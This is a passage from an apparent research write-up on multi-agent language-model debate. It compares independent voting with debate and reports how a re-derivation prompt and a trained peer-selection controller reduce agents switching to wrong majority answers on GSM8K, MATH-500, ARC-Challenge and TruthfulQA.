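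|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 65.2% | 65.3% | 4,500 | 33,500 |
| Qwen3-8B, other questions | 68.2% | 65.5% | 3,000 | 24,300 |
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 55.5% | 56.9% | 2,000 | 22,200 |
| GPT-4o-mini, other questions | 68.9% | 69.6% | 1,700 | 19,500 |

Agents that answered separately did about as well as agents that debated, using between an eleventh and a seventh of the tokens. This supports voting without a debate when tokens are limited. It doesn't show that answering first protects an agent from its peers' influence later, because the debating agents had also answered first. Testing that would require a comparison with agents that see their peers' answers from the start.

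### Re-deriving the key steps before reading peers

Wu and colleagues' debate prompt for their own system instructs each agent to work through the key steps again by itself before reading its peers. The agent should then consider only objections that identify a specific number, formula or factual claim that is wrong. This is more demanding than the instruction to revise only on evidence, which did little against a fluent argument, and it gives the agent something specific to check when reasoning step by step.

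One of their debates shows how this could work. The question was how many loops a particle physics diagram had, given a formula containing 1/(4π)⁶. Agent 1 correctly answered three, while agents 2 and 3 answered six because they mistook the exponent for the number of loops. In the next round, agent 3 worked out that each loop contributes 1/(4π)², so an exponent of six means three loops, and changed its answer. Agent 2 did the same a round later.

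The system also has a trained controller that decides which peers each agent reads and how random its next reply will be. In this debate, it had kept agent 1 from seeing the two wrong answers in the first exchange. The results below are for Qwen3-8B. "Harmful" is the share of correct agents in the minority that switched to a wrong majority's answer, and "beneficial" is the share of wrong agents in the minority that switched to a correct majority's answer.

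| Test set | Harmful, standard debate | Harmful, new system | Beneficial, standard debate | Beneficial, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500 | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

Unlike anonymization for Qwen 32B, the new system made beneficial switches more common and harmful ones rarer, both at once. Accuracy rose on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 12 points. The rates of harmful switches may be based on few cases, especially on GSM8K, where the majority was rarely wrong.

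We don't know how much of this comes from the instruction, because Wu and colleagues did not test it on its own. They did remove the controller's parts and the agents' roles one at a time, and found that choosing which peers an agent reads mattered most. Training the controller took three to five hours on one graphics card and required questions with known answers. The trained system used about a third as many tokens as standard debate.

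The instruction alone needs no training, but a single prompt can't enforce it. The peers' answers are already in the input when the agent starts to write, so they can influence the steps it is supposed to re-derive independently. Batra and colleagues found that many answer changes were predictable before the agent had written any reasoning. A stricter version would use two requests, the first without the peers' answers and the second with them. This adds one request per agent per round. Comparing the two versions would show whether the order of reading matters.
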